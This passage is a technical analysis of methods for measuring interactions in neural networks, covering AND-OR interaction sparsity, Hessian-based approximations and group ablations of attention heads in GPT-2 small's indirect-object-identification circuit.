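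Erramilli also applied the approach to GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5-7B, as later sections describe. Neither study tests this kind of search, because one starts from head groups that earlier research had identified and the other includes all 28 possible pairs. No one has yet shown that unknown head pairs in a trained language model can be recovered from a few dozen masks.

We can still use a sparse fit to choose candidate pairs to measure directly. Checking 50 pairs in the intact model takes at most 151 masks, but it won't find pairs that the fit missed.

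## Testing the claim that networks encode few AND-OR interactions

Sparse recovery works only if a few coefficients account for most of the response. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has argued in more than 20 papers that trained networks meet this condition, so that a few interactions determine the output on any given input.

These interactions are between input variables, such as words in a prompt or regions of an image, not between attention heads or other components. The same mathematics applies, but f(S) is now the output when the variables in S are visible and the rest are masked. The group usually measures the output as the log-odds of the right answer, log(p/(1 − p)).

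### AND terms and OR terms

An AND interaction is the Möbius coefficient under another name. It contributes to the output only when every variable in its set is visible. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give the example of "take it easy", where the three words mean "calm down" only in combination. They define the OR interaction by exchanging the roles of visible and masked:

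I_or(S) = −Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) f(N without L)

An OR interaction contributes when at least one of its variables is visible. In a film review that calls a movie "boring and disappointing", either word alone signals a negative opinion. For non-empty sets, the OR interaction is I(K), the removal interaction defined at the start, so OR interactions are measured from the intact input and AND interactions from the fully masked one.

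### What is guaranteed and what is a finding

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that AND interactions reproduce the output under all 2^n masks. The same holds for any function, including a table of random numbers, because 2^n coefficients can always match 2^n outputs. In one comparison, on a TV news dataset, the full set of interactions has a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹¹ and Shapley values have an error of 131. This gap is not evidence about the network, because the interactions match the outputs exactly by construction, apart from rounding error, while Shapley values provide only n scores.

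Li and Zhang (2023) raise this objection themselves in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, asking whether interactions are merely a mathematical transformation of the output. Evidence that they are more than that has to come from how few interactions are needed and whether the same ones recur. Two later papers add interaction counts for language models: *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) and *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026).

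| Study | Models | Variables | Cut-off for a salient interaction | Salient interactions per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang | Small tabular, image and point-cloud classifiers | 8–10 (point clouds) | 5% of the largest | 20–80 |
| Ren, Gao and colleagues | OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B, Aquila-7B | 10 | 5% of the largest | 29, 51 and 30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Image classifiers, PointNet, language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | 9–10 | 2% of the average total effect | 10–79 |

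These counts are a real finding, because if the outputs for ten variables were independent random numbers, more than half of the 1,024 AND coefficients would exceed 5% of the largest. But 50 interactions is not a tiny number for ten variables, which have only 55 single effects and pairwise interactions in total.

Counting the interactions above a cut-off also doesn't show that the rest can be ignored, since hundreds just below it could add up to a large effect. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by keeping only the 100 largest of the 2,048 AND and OR terms for ten variables (1,024 for nine). The shortened model has an R² of 0.997 over all masks. They computed the terms from the same masks, so this R² measures how well the shortened model compresses the responses, not how well it predicts unseen ones. The compression is still strong, since in the ten-variable case there are only about a tenth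 as many terms as responses.

### A function can be sparse in one basis and dense in another

With x_i = 1 for a visible variable and 0 for a masked one, the OR of n variables is

1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x_n)

Multiplying this out gives a term of +1 or −1 for every non-empty set, so the OR has 2^n − 1 non-zero Möbius coefficients. The AND is the product x₁x₂…x_n, which is a single Möbius term. To get its Fourier expansion, we replace each x_i with (1 − s_i)/2, where s_i is −1 if the variable is visible and +1 if it is masked. The AND then becomes a sum of 2^n terms, all of size 1/2^n, so no term is a better candidate for dropping than any other.

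The table counts the non-zero coefficients, including the constant, for some functions of ten variables.

| Function | AND terms only | OR terms only | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ten variables | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| AND of all ten | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| OR of all ten | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Parity (+1 if an even number are visible, otherwise −1) | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 1 if at least six are visible | 386 | 638 | 1,024 |

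"The network encodes few interactions" therefore describes the network together with a list of permitted terms. Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem using the example of a network that recognises sky from any one of many blue patches, which takes a large number of AND interactions to describe. They treat such an OR as one concept and remove it first. This is reasonable, but each new type of term makes sparsity easier to achieve and so less informative.

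OR terms would be useful for internal components. Describing eleven perfectly redundant heads, a case where the Fourier methods failed earlier, takes 2,047 AND terms but only one OR term.

### The sparsity theorem and its premises

Ren, Gao and colleagues also try to explain why AND interactions are sparse. Let ū(m) be the average output when m of the n variables are visible, minus the output when all are masked. Their theorem has three premises:

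1. No interaction involves more than M variables.
2. ū(m) never falls as m increases.
3. Masking doesn't make the output collapse: for m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p × ū(m), for some constant p.

They checked these on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with ten words per sentence as the variables.

For the first premise, they plotted interaction strength by order and found that high-order interactions were usually close to zero. But they set M = 9 when they calculated the bound, which excludes only the one interaction among all ten words. The premise therefore assumes very little, which is to their credit, because choosing a small M would assume the conclusion. With M = 2, for example, there can be at most 55 interactions whatever the network does.

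The second premise, monotonicity, held for 84.5% to 89.9% of sentences, depending on the model. The other sentences had more salient interactions (averages of 43 to 80, compared with 29 to 51), but these were still only a small fraction of 1,024, so monotonicity is apparently not necessary for sparsity.

Some p satisfies the third premise whenever the averages are positive, so it matters how small p is. The measured values of p were about 0.9 to 1.5. At p = 1.5, showing half of the words preserves at least 35% of the average gain.

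The difficulty lies in getting from these premises to a count. A given set of k variables is fully visible in a random selection of m with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), so

ū(m) = Σ over k of [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] × A(k)

where A(k) is the sum of all interactions of order k. The second and third premises restrict these n sums and say nothing about the individual interactions, which may be large and cancel. The theorem therefore divides by η(k), the size of A(k) as a fraction of the total when every interaction counts as positive. The number of order-k interactions of size τ or more is at most |A(k)|/(τη(k)).

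A dense function can easily satisfy all three premises. One example outputs the number of visible words plus a random fluctuation, chosen so that the fluctuations cancel among masks of the same size. Then ū(m) = m, which rises steadily and gives p = 1. The tenth-order interaction is exactly zero, so M = 9 is allowed. Yet the fluctuations produce hundreds of large interactions. This doesn't violate the theorem, because η is zero above order one and the bound is infinite.

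The bound therefore depends mostly on η, which has to be measured. Measuring it requires computing every interaction, and anyone who has done that can count the large ones directly. Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound weakens when interactions cancel. In their experiments, the bound was between 184 and 293 for the three language models, several times the true counts but well below 1,024.

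The 2026 version drops the limit on order. Zhang and colleagues require only that the average output rises with the number of visible variables and that the change in gain from one step to the next is limited. They report that most inputs meet both criteria. To see what the criteria imply, they sampled 10,000 sequences of averages for each setting and calculated the bound up to a factor of 1/η. They then measured η, which exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of language-model inputs and 86.9% of image-classifier inputs. These measurements are better evidence about cancellation than the earlier paper had, but they describe trained networks and do not follow from the two criteria.

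### Splitting the output into AND and OR parts

With both types of term allowed, there are about twice as many coefficients as outputs, and infinitely many combinations fit exactly. The group chooses among them by dividing the output under each mask into two parts,

f_and(S) = ½f(S) + γ(S)

f_or(S) = ½f(S) − γ(S)

then computing AND interactions from the first part and OR interactions from the second. An optimiser adjusts the 2^n values of γ to minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the interactions, as LASSO does for regression coefficients. The technical note by Li and Zhang also lets the fitted output miss the real one by up to 5% of the total effect, which increases sparsity further. Zhang and colleagues allow 2% of the average effect.

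This criterion doesn't always single out one description. The natural description of the additive function f = x₁ + x₂ is two single effects of 1, but f also equals (x₁ OR x₂) + (x₁ AND x₂), which is one OR interaction of 1 and one AND interaction of 1. Both descriptions have two terms and a total size of 2. Any weighted average of them also has a total size of 2, though it uses all four terms. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish a description with no interactions from one with two. More generally, when f(∅) = 0, every exact description without negative terms has the same total size, f(N), and no exact description has a smaller one.

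Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, tested how much this matters in practice by running the optimisation twice on the same model and sentence, from different random starting values of γ, and comparing the 100 strongest interactions of each type.

| Model | AND interactions in both runs | OR interactions in both runs |
|---|---|---|
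| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

For ten variables, the first figure is barely above chance, since two random selections of 100 from 1,024 would share 9.8% on average. The test is somewhat harsh, because the top 100 probably include many weak interactions whose ranking is unstable. The selections disagree either because many solutions are equally good, as in the example, or because the optimiser stopped early. Chen, Lou and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different local minima, but the objective is convex, so no local minimum is worse than the best solution.

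Their remedy is to analyse two models together, penalising the larger of the two models' values for each interaction and adding a smaller penalty on all the values. In one example with BERT-base and BERT-large, this raised the number of shared interactions among the top 50 from 16 to 25. The result is more stable, but the optimisation now favours agreement between the models, so that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the interactions are real.

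The group's more recent applications use the same split into ½f ± γ. They include *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025), *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026, on fine-tuning), and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026). This ambiguity affects results about particular AND or OR interactions more than results about the output they add up to.

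### Whether the same interactions recur

Li and Zhang found that the same interactions recur on different inputs, which there would be little reason to expect if interactions were an artefact of the arithmetic. Lists of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones across inputs of the same class, and a recurring interaction tended to push the classification in a consistent direction. When Li and Zhang trained networks on data with randomly changed labels, both regularities weakened, which suggests that the interactions reflect something learned from the data.

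Zhang and colleagues obtained similar coverage with lists of 100 interactions (83.0% for faces with glasses and 68.7% for 3D models of motorbikes, each divided into nine parts). Nine parts have 45 single effects and pairs in total, or 90 if AND and OR count separately. A list of 100 could hold all of them, so high coverage might show little more than that most salient interactions are low-order.

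The same concern applies to comparisons between models. Li and Zhang report that between 50% and 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in another network trained for the same task. The overlap was highest for the strongest interactions. It was under 5% for random sets of interactions, but Li and Zhang drew these from all orders, and a fairer control would match the orders of the real ones. Ren, Li and colleagues used a stricter measure that compares the strengths of all interactions. Two residual networks that differed only in their initial weights scored between 0.28 and 0.40 out of 1 on three tabular datasets. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately misleading inputs, raised the scores to between 0.45 and 0.57.

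Low-order interactions seem to be more dependable than high-order ones. Zhang and colleagues trained two image classifiers on separate halves of a dataset and measured how much of the first one's interaction strength reappeared in the second. The share was over 70% for single effects and about 33% at order six. During training, higher-order interactions first weakened and then grew again as the network began to overfit. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) describes this pattern for several architectures, and *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* derives it mathematically.

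### Baseline values and the choice of ten variables

Masking a variable means replacing it with a baseline value, and the choice of baseline affects sparsity. Suppose a network computes the product of two inputs that both equal 3. With a baseline of 0, the only nonzero term is an AND interaction of 9 between the inputs. With a baseline of 1, there are four nonzero terms: a constant of 1, an effect of 2 for each input, and a pair interaction of 4.

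Ren, Li and colleagues say that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as the network, and that how best to choose the baseline is an open problem. They learn the baseline values that make the interactions sparsest, while keeping them close to the average of each variable. Exact matching holds for any baseline, so this loses no accuracy, but the resulting count is low partly because the baselines were chosen to make it low.

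The experiments use only about ten variables because the model has to be run on every possible mask. For language models, the group picks words with a clear meaning as variables and leaves all the others visible. In the SQuAD experiments of Chen, Lou and colleagues, the prompt had at least 30 words and ten were variables, so even the most heavily masked version kept at least two thirds of the text. They acknowledge that the interactions then explain only the effects of the selected words, with the rest of the text held fixed. As a check, they treated every token as a variable in 15-token sentences and report that the salient interactions still matched the outputs well.

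This leaves open how the count grows with the number of variables, n. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* reports that it grows as n^κ, with κ between 0.9 and 1.2 in experiments. At κ = 1.2, 50 interactions among ten variables would become about 1,200 among 144, but this rule was checked on small inputs, so it is a poor guide to inputs 14 times larger. Kang and colleagues' SPEX experiments did mask long inputs in full, and the fit was worse for the longest film reviews than for the shortest. Some of that decline may have occurred because the search missed interactions, and SPEX works in the Fourier basis, so these experiments don't settle whether AND-OR terms remain sparse.

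The results also don't automatically apply to attention heads. Zhang and colleagues regard interactions as properties of the whole network that aren't located in particular neurons or circuits, and they concede that AND-OR terms are not the only possible representation. Testing the claim directly on components would take little extra computation, because Aghilar and colleagues' analysis of ten IOI heads already required the response to all 1,024 masks. The only remaining step would be to count the AND and OR terms needed to represent those responses.

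## Approximating interactions with second-order gradients

The methods so far run the model under many masks and compare the outputs. A researcher with access to the weights can also compute gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. Attribution patching uses a single gradient to estimate the effect of patching each component. But it assumes the output changes linearly with the activations, so its estimate for patching two components together is always the sum of their separate estimates, and it can't reveal interactions. Detecting interactions from gradients requires second derivatives, which measure how the gradient for one component changes as another component changes.

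### Cross terms

Give each component i a dial t_i. At 0 the component keeps the value it computes, at 1 it takes its replacement value, and in between it takes a weighted average of the two. Let F(t) be the output score. Setting every dial to 0 or 1 gives the familiar masks. If δ_i is the shift from the component's value to its replacement, the second-order Taylor expansion around the intact model is

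F(t) ≈ F(0) + Σ_i t_i g_i·δ_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j t_i t_j δ_i·H_ij·δ_j

Here g_i is the gradient of the score with respect to component i's activation, and H_ij contains the second derivatives with respect to the activations of i and j. Together, the H_ij make up the Hessian matrix. Turning only dial i to 1 changes the score by about

g_i·δ_i + ½ δ_i·H_ii·δ_i

The first part is the attribution patching estimate, and the diagonal term corrects it for curvature. Turning dials i and j together adds the cross term δ_i·H_ij·δ_j, which has no factor of ½ because the pair occurs twice in the double sum. The single effects cancel in the pair interaction, leaving

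I(i,j) ≈ −δ_i·H_ij·δ_j

The minus sign appears because I measures harm.

The second-order approximation can be rough, as in the earlier example of two heads that each add 2 to a logit difference. On the probability scale, their interaction is +0.28. The second derivative of the probability at the intact logit difference of 4 is −0.017, so the cross term is (−2)(−2)(−0.017) = −0.068 and the estimated interaction is +0.07. The estimate has the right sign but is only a quarter of the true size, because the probability curve is nearly flat at 4 and bends much more at lower values.

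The formula also needs an extra term if one component feeds the other. In the earlier example of a head that writes 1 and a later head that doubles it, the score is 2(1 − t₁)(1 − t₂). Its mixed second derivative is 2, which gives the correct interaction of −2. This works because ablating the later head with a dial removes whatever that head computes after the earlier edit. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* sets up its edits in the same way. Subtracting fixed amounts from the two heads' outputs instead gives a score of 2 − 2t₁ − 2t₂, and the interaction disappears. The general quantity to compute is therefore the mixed derivative of F with respect to the two dials, which equals δ_i·H_ij·δ_j when neither component feeds the other.

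### One product gives all the pairs for one component

A Hessian-vector product (HVP), which Erramilli also used in the planted test, gives these derivatives without building the whole matrix:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient of the score with respect to all the dials, keeping the computation graph so that the gradient can itself be differentiated.
2. Multiply the gradient by a fixed direction v, which gives a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to all the dials.

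If v is 1 for component i and 0 elsewhere, the number in step 2 is the gradient for dial i. Differentiating it gives the mixed derivative of i with every other component, so one product yields all n − 1 pairs involving i, plus i's diagonal term. Computing all pairs takes n products and gives each pair twice, so the two values can be compared to check the code.

In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, 144 products are enough to measure the cross terms for all 10,296 pairs of heads. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) states that measuring the cross terms would take on the order of n² products for n components, but that would be true only if each product covered a single pair.

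Zhang and Wang estimate that a product takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary backward pass. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward runs, 144 products take about as much as 860 runs, a twelfth of the 10,441 needed for exact measurement. The saving grows in proportion to n. For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, the products would take about 31 hours and cost $63 at the speed assumed in the cost table, compared with 9.7 years and $170,000 for exact measurement. The products would also need more memory, and their results would still be local approximations.

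Zhang and Wang describe a procedure that needs even less compute, which shifts all the components in one product and obtains a correction for each. Because this sets every entry of v to 1, the correction for component i includes its cross terms with all the other components as well as its diagonal term. It equals the correction for patching i alone only if those cross terms sum to zero.

### The interaction as averaged curvature

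The Taylor estimate uses the curvature at a single point. Averaging the mixed derivative over all settings of the two dials makes it exact:

I(i,j) = −∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂²F/∂t_i∂t_j dt_i dt_j

with all other dials at 0. To derive this, one applies the fundamental theorem of calculus twice, once for each dial. The inner integral turns the mixed derivative into a difference between two gradients, and the outer one turns that into the signed sum of the four scores that defines the interaction.

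Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for INT, the interaction between a component and its bypass that separates noising from denoising:

INT = δ_M·H̄·δ_B

The displacements δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component's output and in its bypass when the prompt switches from corrupted to clean. The residual stream's values in the four runs form the corners of a parallelogram, and H̄ is the Hessian of the score averaged over it. The size of INT is therefore at most the product of the two displacements' lengths and the largest curvature in the parallelogram.

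They give two conditions, either of which makes INT zero:

- One of the displacements is zero, so changing the prompt doesn't affect the component or doesn't affect its bypass.
- The effects of moving the component and moving the bypass add throughout the parallelogram. This includes any affine function, but the separate effects may also be curved, as in x² + y².

Neither condition is necessary, since positive curvature in one part of the parallelogram can cancel negative curvature in another.

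When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activation of each of six IOI heads from its clean to its corrupted value, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. This suggests that the average curvature changes little in the direction of the head's own output. But the bypass moved the full distance every time, so the result doesn't show that the Hessian of the intact model would be enough to approximate INT.

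Turning the formula into a useful numerical guarantee is difficult. Bounding the interaction between distant layers requires bounding how much each layer in between can amplify a change. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* derives such a bound for one attention head's response to a change at one earlier token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the bound was 12 to 111 times the measured response when computed from the actual activations, and typically about 170,000 times the measured response when computed from the weights alone. Chaining the bounds across layers would multiply these factors. The paper also found no general rule for predicting the sign of an interaction from the two single effects.

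### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, average curvature along a line instead of over a whole square. They start from Integrated Gradients, which scores an input feature by averaging its gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score is itself a function of the input, so they apply the method to it again, which gives, for i ≠ j,

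Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

with the derivative taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′). Each feature also has a self term Γ_ii, which includes averaged first derivatives. All the terms together add up to f(x) − f(x′), and the terms for one feature add up to its Integrated Gradients score. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, show that applying the operation a third time gives third-order scores with the same property.

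The same formula applies to components if the baseline is the fully ablated model, but Γ_ij does not equal the pair interaction. For the product x₁x₂, with a baseline of 0 and both inputs equal to 1, the whole output is a joint effect. Integrated Hessians assigns ¼ to each of Γ₁₂, Γ₂₁, Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂, so half of the joint effect goes to the self terms. This split is another convention, because the responses to the masks don't determine how to divide the joint effect.

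The integration takes more computation than a single Hessian. Since α and β enter the derivative only as a product, all the evaluation points lie on one line, and k points take k × n HVPs. With 50 points and 144 heads, that is 7,200 HVPs, or about four times the computation needed to ablate every pair exactly. Integrated Hessians is therefore worth considering only when n is much larger. Janizek and colleagues found it slower than existing methods when there were few features but faster when there were many. For 500 features and 1,000 samples, they estimated that a sampled Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours.

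Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. In the earlier example of a neuron that outputs only the excess of its input over 1, two heads that each add 1 have an interaction of −1, but the Hessian of the intact model is zero. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), without retraining the network. A larger β, which is unrelated to the integration variable above, makes the curve follow the ReLU more closely. For a one-layer network, their bound on the number of integration points grows with β², so a closer match takes more computation.

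*SmoothHess* (2023) leaves the network unchanged and uses only first-order gradients to estimate the Hessian of its output, averaged over Gaussian noise in the input. In both cases, the amount of smoothing affects the measured interaction. GPT-2 and Llama use smooth activation functions, but dictionaries of learned features often use ReLU.

### Correcting the effect of one component

Most tests of second-order gradients on language models concern single effects. Zhang and Wang investigated why attribution patching gets these wrong. The relevant curvature comes mostly from the layers downstream of a neuron, not from its own activation function. The curvature of the whole network's output was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting neurons with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse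 than no correction.

Their correction adds the diagonal term ½ δ_i·H_ii·δ_i. To decide where it is needed, they compute a reliability score:

R = |δ_i·H_ii·δ_i| / (2|g_i·δ_i|)

R is the size of the diagonal correction relative to the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, flagging components with R above 0.3 caught 89% of those with a relative error above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had an error that large. R is therefore better for choosing which components to recheck than for measuring their error. On IOI in GPT-2 small, correcting only components with R above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component and used 28% of the compute.

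A single correction can overshoot when the shift is large. The multi-step version divides the shift into K equal parts, recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each part, and adds up the changes. Its error bound shrinks as 1/K². The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
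|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps cut the error by 82%, the largest reduction Zhang and Wang report for a model of this size. On factual recall the error fell by only 8%, and on Pythia-410M a single step doubled it.

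The five-step correction also beat Integrated Hessians by 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points on the nine tasks where Zhang and Wang compared them. They attribute the gap to Integrated Hessians giving the diagonal curvature a weight of ¼ instead of the necessary ½. But the averaged first derivatives in the self terms supply the other ¼ when the function is quadratic. The comparison therefore seems to test a version without those averages, which would make it weak evidence about the full method.

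*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) improves the estimates without using second derivatives. On a single prompt, the errors for many components tend to have the same sign, so the method patches a small sample of components exactly and adds their median error to all the unmeasured estimates. It uses the remaining time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimated effects. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same amount of time for exact patching alone.

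Each component's error also tends to recur across prompts for the same task. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in heads' estimated average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%, without any exact measurements on the new prompts.

None of these results shows that cross terms predict pair interactions, which even perfect single effects leave undetermined.

### Saturation can hide a backup

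Let a and b be the activation levels of two components, with 1 for intact and 0 for ablated, and consider two possible response functions:

- h(a,b) = a + b − ab
- g(a,b) = 1 − (1 − a)²(1 − b)²

Both agree with the OR model on all four masks, so they have an interaction of +1. They differ only at points between the masks. The mixed derivative of h is −1 everywhere, and both shifts are −1, so the cross term is (−1)(−1)(−1) = −1 and the estimated interaction is exactly +1.

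For g, the derivatives are:

- ∂g/∂a = 2(1 − a)(1 − b)²
- ∂²g/∂a² = −2(1 − b)²
- ∂²g/∂a∂b = −4(1 − a)(1 − b)

All three are zero at (1,1), as are the corresponding derivatives for b.

| Calculated for the OR response | h | g |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of removing either component | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated interaction from the cross term | +1 | 0 |
| True interaction | +1 | +1 |
| Integrated Hessians, Γ_ab | −0.25 | −0.36 |

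The second-order estimate for g is the same as for two components that do nothing. Higher derivatives don't solve the problem in general, because replacing the squares in g with high enough powers makes any given number of derivatives vanish. The reliability score doesn't help either, because the single effects really are zero, so attribution patching has no error to correct.

Integrated Hessians does detect the interaction in g because its path weakens both components together. Janizek and colleagues give a similar example, a network that computes XOR. Its output is flat around every real input although the two features interact strongly. But Γ_ab differs between g and h, even though they respond identically to every mask, because it depends on partly ablated states that an ablation experiment never produces.

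The multi-step correction misses the backup because it moves one component at a time. With b intact, the mixed derivative of g is zero for every value of a. It is −1 at (½, ½), where both components are half ablated, and this happens to equal the exact interaction. Setting every dial in the model to ½ would estimate the interactions for all pairs this way with n products, but a language model with every head half ablated may no longer perform the task.

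For backup components, a large cross term is a good reason to run the joint ablation, but a cross term near zero doesn't rule out an interaction. The example of g extends Gong and colleagues' result on dormant backups from gradients to second derivatives at the intact model.

A researcher who already suspects which components have backups can easily measure the interactions directly. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers alone, and then together with each of the other 141 heads in turn, takes 142 masks. Using this method, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the name movers raises the effect of the backup head L10H2 from 0.05 to 0.31.

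A researcher without such a suspicion can check the cross terms against exact joint ablations of randomly chosen pairs. If 300 random pairs with small cross terms contain no large interaction, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of such pairs have one. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so about 100 large interactions could still go undetected.

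## Grouping components into coarser units

A researcher can ablate components in groups instead of one at a time. Sorting GPT-2 small's 144 heads into three groups gives eight group masks, which would take about five seconds to run at the speed assumed in the cost table. Measuring every head and every pair of heads takes 10,441 masks. Treating each of the 12 layers as a group gives 4,096 masks, few enough to measure interactions of every order between layers.

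### What a group interaction adds up

For two groups A and B with no members in common, the group interaction has the same form as the pair interaction:

I(A,B) = Δ(A ∪ B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Since a set's removal effect is the total of the interactions within it, Δ(A ∪ B) includes every set of components drawn from the two groups, and subtracting Δ(A) and Δ(B) takes out the sets that lie entirely inside one of them. What remains is

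I(A,B) = Σ of I(K) over all sets K with members in both A and B

If two groups have a and b members, there are (2^a − 1)(2^b − 1) sets that include at least one member of each group and nothing outside them. For the three name movers and eight backup heads of the IOI circuit, that is 7 × 255 = 1,785 sets, of which only 24 are pairs.

Pair interactions can cancel when components are grouped. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions between the S-inhibition head L8H10 and heads from other parts of the circuit. Its pair interactions with the nine heads that detect the repeated name total −0.679, and those with the two negative name movers total +0.667. If a researcher put those 11 heads into one group, their pair interactions with L8H10 would sum to −0.012.

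Groups can also cover the whole model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split GPT-2 small into the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the other 118. Patching in values from the corrupted prompt lowers the logit difference by 4.75 for the circuit, 1.44 for the other heads and 3.68 for all 144 together, an interaction of about −2.5. The other heads help while the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is patched. Four masks are enough to show this, but the −2.5 is a sum over about 2 × 10^43 sets of heads, so it doesn't identify which heads change from helping to hurting.

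The sum includes considerably fewer interactions when one group is a single head. Gong and colleagues prove that removing a group changes the effect of removing a head by the sum of all interactions linking that head to the group. For one head and the three name movers, the sum covers seven sets, each containing the head and at least one name mover.

### Three groups of heads in the IOI task

Erramilli measured the interactions between three groups of IOI heads: the three name movers, the eight backup name movers and the two negative name movers. On one prompt template, mean-ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and ablating the backups lowered it by 0.350. If these effects were additive, ablating both groups would lower it by 0.813, but it fell by 1.869, so the interaction is about 1.06. If the intact model favoured the correct name by 1.5, the additive estimate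 would leave that name 0.69 ahead after both ablations, when it would actually be 0.37 behind.

Erramilli then repeated the measurements over eight prompt conditions (four wordings, each with the names in two orders) and with two kinds of ablation.

| Groups | Sets of heads in the sum | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary and negative | 21 | 1.830 | 1.681 |
| Primary and backup | 1,785 | 1.08 | 1.268 |
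| Backup and negative | 765 | 0.50 | 0.518 |
| All three, after subtracting the pairs | 5,355 | 0.319 | 0.601 |

The order of the three pairs was the same in all eight conditions and under both ablations, so it is unlikely to be the result of one wording or replacement value. Pairs don't capture all of the interaction even between groups, because a three-way remainder is left over.

The largest interaction, between the primary heads and the negative heads, is positive, as it would be for redundant groups, but these two groups have opposing effects on the logit difference. Under mean ablation, removing the negative heads raises the logit difference by 2.270 when the primary heads are present, but by only 0.44 when the primary heads have also been removed. This is because the negative heads suppress names that other heads have already copied, and without the primary heads there is less to suppress.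 A positive interaction between two groups therefore does not show that one is a backup for the other.

Erramilli also divides each interaction by the number of head pairs. Under mean ablation, the primary-negative value is then 6.8 times the primary-backup value, which shows that the ordering isn't due to group size. The quotient is not the average pair interaction, though, because the interaction between the primary and backup heads includes terms for 1,761 larger sets of heads as well as the 24 pairs.

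A separate experiment tested whether these interactions help predict responses to new masks. Erramilli ran 240 masks on a single template, ablating different numbers of heads from each group. The baseline model was the sum of three curves, one per group, each relating the number of ablated heads to the drop in score. Each interaction term was the product of the fractions of heads ablated in two groups.

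| Model | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| Groups add | 0.752 |
| Separate additive effect for every head | 0.759 |
| Groups add, plus backup-negative term | 0.754 |
| Groups add, plus primary-backup term | 0.774 |
| Groups add, plus primary-negative term | 0.887 |
| Groups add, plus all three terms | 0.907 |

Giving every head its own effect barely helps, so the baseline's main problem is the missing interactions rather than the grouping. The primary-backup term adds little, even though the interaction it represents is above 1 and Erramilli oversampled masks with at least two primary heads ablated. That interaction was measured with both groups completely ablated, and few of the masks come close to that. The product term also assumes that the interaction grows steadily with the number of heads ablated, whereas a backup may respond mainly when the last name mover is ablated.

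### What the groups conceal

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each of the eight backups interacts with the three name movers as a group. The third column is the sum of the first two. "Name-mover-like" describes heads that, like the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it.

| Backup head | Removal effect, intact model | Interaction with name movers | Removal effect, name movers gone | Name-mover-like |
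|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | +0.113 | −0.015 | +0.10 | yes |
| L10H1 | +0.110 | +0.017 | +0.13 | yes |
| L9H0 | −0.024 | +0.009 | −0.02 | yes |
| L10H6 | +0.177 | +0.097 | +0.27 | yes |
| L9H7 | +0.336 | +0.028 | +0.36 | no |
| L11H9 | +0.045 | +0.066 | +0.11 | no |
| L10H2 | +0.052 | +0.260 | +0.31 | no |
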